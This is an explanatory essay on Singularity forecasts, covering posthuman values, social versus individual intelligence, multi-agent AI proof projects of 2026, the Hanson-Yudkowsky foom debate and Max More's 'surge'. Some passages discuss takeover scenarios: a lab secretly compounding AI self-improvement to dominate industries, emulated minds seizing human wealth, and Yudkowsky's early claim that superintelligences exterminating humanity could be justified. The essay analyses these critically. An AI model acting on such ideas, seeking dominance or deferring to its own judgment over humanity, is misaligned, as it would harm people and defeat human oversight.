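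By the end of 2026 AI systems finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had worked on for decades. When Allen, Greaves and Stross were writing, such abilities seemed remote to most researchers. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI no longer looks extreme. But it is too early to call his forecasts right overall, because his scenario for 2019 also included reliable household robots and full-body virtual touch, which remain well behind the software. Whether AI counts as human-level in 2029 will depend on whether the test includes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

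In 2002, Kurzweil and the software pioneer Mitch Kapor bet $20,000, under written rules, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In an experiment published in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. The bet sets a harder test, in which each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must fool at least two of the judges and also rank as high as most of the people for seeming human.

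## Do visions of posthuman life describe anything but present-day people with more power?

Posthumans are beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. Nobody can yet check forecasts about them the way we can check a forecast about machines once its date arrives, but readers can still ask whether they make sense. One common objection is that these forecasts undercut themselves. Transhumanists promise that minds and bodies will change beyond recognition, but the beings they describe share their tastes, ambitions and sense of self. Critics suspect that forecasters have imagined themselves with longer lives, better memories and more money.

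### Pianos and venture capital

In 1998 the Australian writer Damien Broderick responded to people who feared that life without death would lose its sweetness. He argued that a single century is so short that few people in middle age take up the violin, learn a new language or study the mathematics they missed at school. With endless time and minds that did not decay, people would. His answer to what they would do with such freedom was "whatever you wish", and he expected science to become "one of the great diversions" of the endless future, with many people following it as informed spectators.

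The life Broderick describes would suit a well-read person who has just retired. People who had only recently stopped ageing would presumably keep the tastes they already had, so he may well be right about their first hundred years, but he was writing about lives without end.

Kurzweil's 1999 book closes with a conversation between the author and Molly, a woman of the 1990s who by 2099 lives as software on the Web. She attends at the same time to a symphony, three companions, the conversation and a dream or two. Her net worth is about $149 billion in 1999 money, which puts her at roughly the eightieth percentile. Bill Gates is still the richest man in the world. She has not thought about needs for decades, but she has desires. In the past year she wanted to invest in more than five thousand business ventures and could afford barely a third of them.

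These dialogues are weak evidence of what Kurzweil believes, because he wrote them partly as comedy and Molly has to talk in a way readers can follow. But he has said similar things seriously. At the 2017 SXSW festival, IBTimes UK reported, he predicted that connecting brains to computers would make people funnier, sexier and better at music. He said they would "exemplify all the things that we value in humans to a greater degree", which is almost exactly what the critics accuse him of predicting.

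Other passages in Kurzweil are stranger. *Singularity Review*, a review of his 2005 book, lists features of life after the Singularity, including minds with no original body, direct experience of other people's thoughts and feelings, and permanent merger with another consciousness. In one dialogue from that book, the Molly of 2104 explains that she can combine her thought patterns with someone else's to create a merged identity. The Molly of 2004 replies, "We call it falling in love." The joke makes the idea sound more familiar than it is. Two people in love can still disagree or separate, but it is unclear whether there would still be two people to do so after a permanent merger.

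The forecasters knew that their temperaments played a part in their forecasts. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fit "some kind of inner needs". When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas on an email list that September, Yudkowsky contributed a parody of the King James Bible in which each man sees the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it". The economist expects it to obey economics, while science-fiction authors who had watched the space programme run short of money expect it to fail for lack of infrastructure. A belief's origin does not make it false, however, since an economist may expect economics to apply because it does.

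### The dilemma

The objection is harder to dismiss when put as a dilemma. If posthumans want roughly what people want now, the forecast is parochial, because the transformation it predicts is only the present on a larger scale. If they want something else, nobody alive can say what that will be, and it is hard to see why anyone should hope to become posthuman, since any reason a person could give today rests on what people want today.

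Vinge noticed that even familiar people who develop gradually would eventually become something else. He could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but thought that to live a million he would have to become "something greater, ultimately something much, much greater". At ten years per skill, a million years is enough to master 100,000 skills like the violin and languages in Broderick's example. Either a person would never tire of learning them, which would itself be a large change in human psychology, or they would run out of hobbies very early. Vinge did not object to becoming something greater, but he saw that the goal was no longer what it had seemed.

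Some forecasters have taken both positions. Broderick, who foresaw adult music lessons, also wrote in *Excerpts from The Spike* that once a machine takes charge of its own development, the future "starts to go completely opaque". According to the participants' description of Kurzweil's 2024 SXSW session, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI "will reflect our humanity", and by 2045 a connection between brain and cloud will expand consciousness "in ways we can barely imagine". These statements are compatible if posthumans keep human values while their experiences become unimaginable, but then the forecaster has to explain why the values would stay the same while everything else about the mind changes.

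### Goldfish, insects and general minds

Vinge took the second side of the dilemma. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and the interviewer were doing that afternoon, and that people would be in the same position with anything much smarter than themselves. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did.

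Hanson's own comment attacked the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds stand on a ladder and that each is baffled by anything a few rungs up. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and narrow ones, which cannot. Humans are general systems, and so are some very stupid computers, which can follow almost anything if someone spells it out in enough detail. A person who knows enough about minds in general should therefore be able to grasp the general nature of a much greater mind. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a lot. He contrasted this with the gap between any computer and a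 wristwatch, which is a difference in kind.

This is a good argument about what people could understand in principle, but a weaker one about what they could understand in practice. A person working through a computer program by hand at one step per second would complete about 2.5 billion steps in an eighty-year life, and an ordinary processor does that many in about a second. Sullivan granted that some ideas might be too big for a human memory to hold. Hanson's argument also works best when someone can explain the ideas, and forecasters have no posthumans to explain things to them.

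Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and softened his claim, holding only that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had come to find a more intelligible kind of superhuman plausible. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, but it would draw on vastly richer unconscious processes, so to others it would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that it was hard to object much to the new wording. In the 2008 interview with Orban, however, Vinge still placed himself closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the event horizon.

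Hal Finney, a programmer on the email list, suggested that even insects predict people fairly well. A butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and this model works on humans. Lice and cockroaches have thrived around people without any idea of what people are thinking. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour. This is reassuring for anyone who hopes to live alongside posthumans, but it does not help with the second half of the dilemma, whether to become one, because predicting how a creature behaves does not show whether one would enjoy being that creature.

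In the same interview, Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with him on everything except the word "singularity", because someone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge accepted that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. Moravec may be right that participants will understand each stage when they reach it, but he still cannot say in advance where the change will lead.

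### Predicting from the makers' values

In his 1998 comments, Bostrom proposed a way to predict posthuman behaviour without understanding posthuman thought. He objected to defining the Singularity as unpredictable because, taken literally, this would make it impossible to know anything about the world afterwards, and nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well. He argued that people can influence what posthumans value, since posthumans will either be made by people or be people who have changed. Posthumans could then use advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. To predict the outcome, it would be enough to know what the most influential people want at about the time the first superintelligence appears. In this view, which Bostrom called the track hypothesis, the future has a small number of tracks, one for each plausible value, and each leads to a world that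 contains as much of that value as possible.

Bostrom saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to rebel against its purpose and choose a worthier one, since that tendency would be a feature of human psychology. A superintelligence might devote itself to turning the universe into park benches if someone built it with that goal. He also separated two kinds of ignorance that the dilemma conflates. People might know that a future civilisation aims to maximise pleasure without knowing what its pleasures feel like.

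This answers much of the charge of parochialism. If the makers deliberately pass on their values, we should expect posthumans to care about recognisably human things, and predicting this is not a failure of imagination. But Bostrom assumed that the makers would make no serious mistake, and his later book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how easily they could. His method also requires a forecaster in 1998 to predict the values of influential people several decades later, which is about as unreliable as any other social prediction. And it doesn't support Broderick's violins, because a value such as pleasure or knowledge is compatible with almost any way of spending the day.

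Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the Singularity, made this objection in his 1998 essay. He wrote that people who ask how the Singularity will change our world "export our default assumptions and simulate the imagined change". As a test, he proposed that anyone who wants to argue about life afterwards must be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI, one with no human common sense to fill the gaps. The defaults come from evolution, physics at everyday scales and the strategic dealings of mortal creatures, and he expected none of these to survive. Very few descriptions of posthuman life pass his test, and Molly's interest in venture capital is one that fails.

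Yudkowsky then concluded that the Singularity was good anyway. He could not work out the ultimate good, but he was willing to defer to superintelligent beings because they would be better at finding it and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so compelling that a person upgraded to their level would agree. The essay therefore accepts that nobody knows what posthumans will want, but still gives a reason to welcome them. That reason assumes that moral questions have true answers and that clever beings are moved by those answers. The second assumption seems to be generalized from humans, the only clever beings anyone had observed. Bostrom's park benches are a direct counterexample to it, and Yudkowsky himself later gave it up. Vinge found the essay appealing and distrusted it for that reason. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have claimed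 that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

### Giving up the fixed self

The dilemma also assumes a "we" who might or might not want to become posthuman, an assumption Chislenko wanted to drop. He noted that changing something beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and he called this "death forward". He argued that the threat is subjective and so is its cure, which is to "junk the outdated concept of static identity, and think of yourself as a process". A process can continue through any amount of change, so there would be no moment at which the old person was lost.

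Vinge thought the puzzle went deeper. In Finney and colleagues' email debate, he compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. Someone could say the embryo has merely been enhanced, but the change is so large that it seems odd to describe the child as the embryo moving along to better things. Chislenko's advice may make change less frightening, but it cannot show that a given change is an improvement, since dementia is also a continuous process.

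An essay that Vinge wrote in 1996 and appended to his replies probably goes furthest in imagining something other than a person with more power, and it does so without giving posthumans human hobbies. It still draws on two familiar models, bacteria and companies. Bacteria trade genes across an immense range of types, so losers in the competition still contribute to later solutions. Companies grow, merge and split up, and the knowledge inside a failed one often survives elsewhere. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, that behaved in both these ways. They would form a very large self for a hard problem and break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, when that was more efficient. He admitted that this undermines the idea of a persistent self, which is basic to most people's existence, but he thought such a world need not be cruel.

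Chislenko's ideal future kept the market economy, though he was prepared to do without the individual. He expected lasting structures to dissolve into temporary assemblages, each built for one purpose and then dropped. But when he described the transcendent world he would like to see, he wrote of "a free-market Society of Mind", with many goals and no coercion.

### Human minds on purpose

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers will learn to copy particular human brains into computers before they can build equally capable AI by other means. Because these copies, called "ems" (short for emulations), start out as human minds, Hanson can apply ordinary social science to them instead of guessing at new kinds of mind. His ems earn wages close to subsistence and spend much of their time working, while biological humans live away from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement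 on their investments. The usual charge of parochialism applies to this forecast, but it is not a serious objection because Hanson assumes human psychology from the start.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, attacked Hanson's book on Econlib in June 2016. They disagreed first about how much people have already changed. Hanson thinks future habits and attitudes will probably differ from ours as much as ours differ from our ancestors', and that historical fiction misleads readers by making ancestors too modern. Caplan sees "a largely constant human nature", and Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians make at least as much sense to him as modern ones. Both could be right, because Hanson is talking about attitudes and Caplan mostly about motives. Caplan's evidence is also skewed, since people keep reading old books partly because they recognise themselves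 in them.

Caplan's objection about selection is stronger. Hanson repeatedly reasons that ems will do something because humans typically do it, but he also says that only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans will be copied. Caplan asks why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. That choice would make em society unlike any human society, even though every em would be an exact copy of a real human, with the same psychology.

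The ems' character also determines whether anybody else survives them. Hanson expects ems to leave human property alone, partly because both groups would depend on the same legal and financial system. But ems think so fast, Caplan calculates, that even a 0.5% chance of each generation seizing human wealth would add up to about 40% over one calendar year, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. Caplan also argues that em-makers would select so heavily for docility that ems would pose no serious threat. Replying to other readers below the review, Hanson doubted that control would be so easy and asked them to consider how much control stockholders really have over public companies.

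Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whose future the book describes. Hanson tells his readers that it is about their descendants, by which he means ems (brain emulations). Caplan replies that he and almost everyone else would call biological humans their descendants, and complains that the book hardly mentions them. The question is whether to want to become ems, and neither facts about brain emulation nor a detailed forecast of ems' wages can answer it.

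### Who does the driving

Unlike most of these writers, the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder (2011) argues in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* that no amount of intelligence can be the main driver of change, because "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver", and values ultimately depend on physical form. He offers this as part of a rival set of assumptions called the Rewilding, in which successful technology becomes more like a natural system and needs less direction. He admits that all of it could be wrong, but he wants to stop the Singularity from becoming the only future that people plan for.

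If Schroeder is right, Molly is an implausible character, because she has lost her body but kept her ambitions. A being that never went hungry, aged or fell ill would have different values, and greater intelligence would only help it pursue them. The physicist Michael Nielsen made a related point in 1998 when he questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to dominate people, observing that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Present-day chatbots complicate Schroeder's argument, since they have no bodies and whatever preferences they show come from their training. He could answer that the training text was written by people who do have bodies. Either way, a system's capability does not determine its preferences.

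For the same reason, the projection objection does not affect many Singularity forecasts. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is a claim about what machines will be able to do, and testers can check it without knowing what the machines or their users will enjoy. Good's feedback loop requires a machine that can design better machines, whatever its other goals. The objection does not affect claims about physical limits either. Nielsen noted that even a dominant AI would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light.

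The objection seriously weakens descriptions of posthuman daily life and the promise that people would like it, though how much depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. The first people to decide whether to stop ageing, connect their brains to computers or copy themselves will be ordinary humans with present-day tastes, so Broderick and Kurzweil may be good guides to what they choose. Those choices would then shape the tastes of the next people to choose, and at each step the wants of people alive now become a less reliable basis for forecasts.

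## Does intelligence belong to single minds or to societies?

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with any single person, and Kurzweil's milestone for 2019 was a computer that matched one human brain. Both treat the individual mind as the unit of intelligence, which many critics think is a mistake. People design aircraft and feed cities through firms, markets, laws and libraries that hold far more knowledge than anybody who works in them. Social computation is the processing of information by such groups and institutions, which reach results that no member could reach alone. If most human intelligence is of this kind, a machine cleverer than any person might still be much less capable than the society around it, and a forecast based on the power of single machines would track the wrong quantity.

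### How a market computes

The standard example is the price system. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can make good use of facts that no one person holds in full. Much of what matters is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Officials cannot collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and decisions often depend on those differences.

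Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer because a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Users don't need to know why, only that tin has become more expensive. To see how the market responds, imagine four manufacturers that each use 10 tonnes a month at $20 a kilogram. Each manufacturer alone knows the price at which a substitute becomes the better buy for it. Monthly supply then falls from 40 tonnes to 20.

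| Manufacturer | Switches to a substitute if tin costs more than | What it does at $26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pewter maker | $22 | Stops buying |
| Food canner | $24 | Stops buying |
| Bronze founder | $30 | Keeps buying 10 tonnes |
| Solder maker | $45 | Keeps buying 10 tonnes |

At $20, buyers want twice as much tin as there is. They bid against one another until the price passes $24, when demand falls to 20 tonnes. The two firms that can replace tin most cheaply have switched to substitutes, which cost them an extra $60,000 a month. An official who halved every firm's ration would have cost the four firms $205,000. To do as well as the market, the official would need to know all four firms' private thresholds, whereas each firm needed to know only its own threshold and the public price. The substitutes then become more expensive too, so people who have never heard of the mine also adjust.

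In Hayek's tin example, each buyer decides only whether to keep buying, and these separate decisions together allocate the world's tin. Hayek called this a "marvel" and admitted that he chose the word to shock readers out of taking it for granted. He also granted that real adjustments are never perfect, and that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same answer. His example also hides that prices leave out the harm to neighbours who breathe the smelter's smoke, and that they give more weight to the wants of people with more money.

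Hayek was arguing against central planning, and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later replied that modern computers and telecommunications could do the planner's calculations. That answers only half of the objection, because even a fast enough machine still needs the facts. The canner may not work out its threshold until the price forces it to, and it has a reason to lie to any official who sets its ration. An immensely intelligent planner would face the same difficulty unless it could observe every factory for itself.

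### Where the critics find intelligence

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by comparing that year's machines with all human intelligence, which he measures by multiplying the capacity of one brain by the number of people. On that measure, several billion people living in isolation would be as intelligent as a civilisation of the same size. The calculation leaves out how people are organised, which the critics regard as the most important factor.

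In the comments on Vinge's paper that Hanson collected in 1998, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, argued that people have to specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows, while each new product draws on more specialisms. A group that is too small will therefore lack some skill it needs, and hiring the missing experts makes it larger. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep inventing indefinitely would be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. This fits the Singularity he expected. In an email that May, *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Sandberg (1998) rejected a "spike" that one person or a few people set off within days or weeks, in favour of a "swell" that much of the research community, or perhaps all of society, would start and that might take a decade.

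Sandberg's guess depends on how long people take to learn. A chemist who needs patent law must study it for years or find a lawyer. But a language model trained on what both professions have published can draw on either, and its owner can start another copy within minutes. An inventing group may need as many skills as Sandberg thought, but far fewer separately educated minds.

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, expects superintelligence to arise in the network that connects people and computers, which he calls the global brain. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* explains this by stigmergy, the unplanned collaboration of agents who alter a shared environment. Ants do this when they follow one another's scent trails. On the web, the choices of past users improve the answers that later users get, and people who build on each other's contributions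 produce knowledge that none of them planned. The network is also getting faster. Heylighen estimates that a letter carried on horseback moved information at about 0.03 bits per second, while fibre-optic cables carry billions.

Heylighen later used this view against the idea of a machine that improves itself in isolation. In "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argued that intelligence depends on constant, rich exchange with the outside world through senses and actions, which a sealed system lacks. This is a serious objection to the idea that an isolated machine could become omniscient by thought alone. It has less force against the systems companies have since built, because developers train them on human writing and let them run programs, search the web and learn from the results.

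The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the Singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) identifies it with the industrial revolution and considers it over by the end of 1918. The nineteenth century had unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting transformation of human life and a fusion of people with machines. It also produced "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", by which he means markets and bureaucracies. These systems keep expanding and are indifferent even to the people who staff them. Shalizi does not attribute purposes to them or think they are intelligent in the way that people experience intelligence.

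He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it shows how loose Kurzweil's definition is. If a Singularity is a period of rapid technological change that irreversibly transforms human life, the nineteenth century qualifies. It does not qualify under Good's definition, because no market or ministry designed a better successor that went on to design a better one still. Industrial economies also took decades to double in size, because nearly every step depended on human thought or labour. The economist Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) describes markets, corporations and professions as "slow-AI" systems and suggests that the newest such systems are fast and may become autonomous.

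In 2025 Shalizi, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans applied the comparison to large AI models in a *Science* article, "Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies". They argued that it is a mistake to see such models mainly as intelligent agents, and compared them instead to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people have learned. A model condenses a huge body of text into something a person can consult, much as a price condenses the state of the tin trade. The comparison explains well where a model's abilities come from. It is less helpful for a system that picks its own next step, tests the result and carries on for days, because such a system acts in the world even though it is made out of human culture.

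Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what they did for the wider economy. The authors therefore call the picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They forecast that billions of people will work with hundreds of billions of AI agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

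The history that Evans and colleagues present is less one-sided than they suggest. The primate research they cite links bigger groups to bigger brains, so individual brains did improve at that step. The later steps all took place among creatures that could not copy a trained brain or transfer a whole memory. Although Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, nothing in their account of agents that divide and recombine requires a human.

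### Conversations inside one model

Part of their case rests on an experiment that two of them, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, ran with others. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and following instructions to four ordinary models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long workings before they answer. Another model then marked each set of workings for features of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer, a change of viewpoint, or a clash between viewpoints.

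Both reasoning models showed these features much more often. When Kim and colleagues compared workings on the same problem and adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose and answer a question, and 21 points more likely to shift viewpoint. On one chemistry problem, its workings included objections to its own assumptions, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer. The marking model also sorted the workings into distinct "voices" with different personalities and expertise. The researchers tested this ability on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and the model's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number.

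To test whether the conversational style helps, the researchers altered a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and artificially strengthened it. They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%.

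Other results from the same experiment make the doubling harder to interpret. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy by only about three points, to 23.8%, so the model was not relying on it much. Conversational features chosen at random beat other random features by about four points, so most of the gain came from this one feature and little from conversation in general. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, which a solitary thinker can do as well. In the researchers' statistical model, such habits of checking and planning account for roughly a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from the conversational style or from something else that the feature changes.

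A third experiment trained a model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and conversational features became more common even though they weren't rewarded. Kim and colleagues also gave some models a head start by training them first on worked dialogues, and gave others the same problems worked by a single voice. After 40 steps, the dialogue group had reached 38% and the single-voice group 28%. With a different small model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The model that had no head start eventually caught up.

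Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. This claim is stronger than the evidence, because the causal tests used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. For large models, conversation and accuracy are only statistically associated. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imitating a discussion.

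Even if they are right that good reasoning needs a society, their finding is a poor argument against the lone machine, because it shows a single model generating the society it needs. Such a model would not need colleagues to challenge its ideas, though it would still lack the shipper's knowledge of the half-empty steamer, since all its voices draw on the same training.

### Societies of machines

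A Singularitarian can accept everything the critics say about human intelligence and reply that machines can form societies too. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies start with everything the original learned, exchange messages at electronic speed and run around the clock. In 2026, several teams of agents showed what such groups can achieve.

The best documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians have long wanted to rewrite it in a form that a computer can check line by line, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do so, planned to take years. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that dozens of agents running its Claude model had completed the rewrite in 11 days.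 They wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced about six billion tokens (fragments of words). A typist working at 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly a thousand years to type that much.

The first attempts failed. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to attempt next, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that others can find and reuse it. DAPLab (2026) concludes that the agents' environment matters as much as the models. The laboratory has an interest in saying so, and Tianyi Peng of DAPLab also led the work at Anthropic, but the failed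 runs support the conclusion.

Prove2Me works on the principle that Hayek admired in prices. An agent can use a theorem knowing only what the theorem states and that Lean has accepted it, without reading a proof that may run to thousands of lines. The map of theorems is also an example of Heylighen's stigmergy, since each agent changes a shared environment and the others respond. The project supports the critics' belief that organisation matters, and also shows a machine society doing in days what a human society expected to spend years on.

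People still contributed a great deal. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that three mathematicians had already written up, and they used Lean and its library of existing results, to which many volunteers had contributed. Peng set the goal and occasionally named priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Anthropic says that only the checking was new, and contrasts the project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

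In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project into Lean, producing about 16 million lines of code. The Stacks Project is a mathematics reference work of about 7,654 pages, which Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005 and other mathematicians have been extending ever since, so here too people had already supplied the mathematics. The company was unsure at first that the translation would work, because the definitions and theorems build on one another and all had to stay consistent. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom imposed a loose hierarchy and let the agents find tasks for themselves, though at first one of its human experts in Lean had to teach them taste.

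Mathematics suits this kind of teamwork unusually well because Lean can check every step with very little computation, and agents cannot dispute the result. Without such a check, agents are more likely to get in each other's way. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. When they reached the hardest test, compiling the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them making progress again by using an existing compiler to split the problem into separate parts.

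Human institutions mostly handle problems that are harder to divide and check than a formal proof. Members of a society want different things, hide information from one another and cannot look up the right answer. Courts, contracts and prices exist largely for this reason, and agents that share a goal and a proof checker hardly need them. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so a hundred of them could make the same mistake. Lean would have caught such a mistake in the Fermat project, but copies advising a government on its budget would have no comparable check.

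### One project against the world economy

A fast society of machines could be spread across the whole economy or belong to a single laboratory. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated which was more likely in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The book begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

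Hanson's real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build better ones still. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had a better start on an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped him much, because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AIs.

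Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count because better tools helped the engineers without improving their brains. An AI that improves AI, he argued, changes what makes the improvements. He called the decisive factor recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that builds up from early wins explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build up such an advantage faster than human teams with tools.

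Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide whether one competitor could pull far ahead. Hanson listed conditions that make this possible, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep rivals close, such as information leaks, shared standards and the need to get inputs from one another. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. They still disagreed about whether intelligence depends on a few large ideas, which one team could find first, or on a great many small ones scattered among thousands of people.

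The proof projects of 2026 give some support to each side. In the Fermat project each theorem became a tool for proving the next, and one company's agents overtook a whole community of mathematicians. The loop was only partly recursive, however, because the agents themselves did not get cleverer during the project. They also depended on a public library, a shared standard for proofs and a university's platform, as Hanson's argument would predict. Anthropic published the finished proof, and anyone can use Prove2Me. By November Axiom Math, a company founded in March 2025, had completed a formalisation with even more lines of code. But mathematicians publish by custom, and a laboratory whose agents had learned to improve its own AI would have a strong motive to behave like UberTool.

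The critics' argument is compatible with rapid change. Heylighen, who rejects the isolated superintelligence, extrapolates his own growth curve to a singularity around 2040, five years before Kurzweil's. Hanson doubts that one project could overtake the world, yet the economy of copied brains in *The Age of Em* doubles every month or so. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the mathematical models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found that even small increasing returns, where each gain makes the next one easier, tend to produce radical growth. Such returns can arise in a society as easily as in a single mind.

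The social argument does make it very unlikely that a lone machine will outthink everyone without drawing on anybody else's knowledge. How fast a society of machines could move depends on how often it has to wait for something it cannot produce itself, such as a fact that only a distant factory manager knows, a laboratory result or, as Max More objected in 1998, the cooperation of people and firms. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem rarely had to wait, because nearly everything they needed already existed as text and code.

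## How fast do institutions take up a new technology?

Most work outside mathematics has to wait for other people, such as customers, regulators or builders. In 1998 the philosopher Max More, who had helped found the transhumanist movement, raised this objection in a comment on Vinge's paper. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, and he looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself. But he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even a sudden leap in machine intelligence would change the world gradually, because a superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others" to get much done.

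### More's surge and Vinge's replies

Max More thought computer scientists found it easier than economists to imagine all the old rules vanishing overnight. He argued that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and to deal with people, companies and other machines, mostly at the pace of the organisations that dominate the economy. As it became part of that economy, it would speed up other processes and slightly speed up the economy as a whole. His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had appeared only in the few years before he wrote, after firms reorganised their work around them.

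Max More thought the size of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He expected a handful to make little difference. If millions of fast but human-level minds worked together, he expected swift improvements but no sudden break. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics when the superintelligence appeared.

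The point about numbers matters less now that companies can copy a model at will. They still need money, experiments and cooperation, because extra copies do not make a customer sign a contract sooner.

In a brief reply to More, Vinge said he expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He supported this expectation by referring More to his earlier analogy with the way human thought outran natural selection. Hanson complained on an email list that Vinge's willingness to consider a slower transition was no substitute for "an analysis in favor of his radical claim". The analogy also doesn't address More's point about what happens after the thinking is done.

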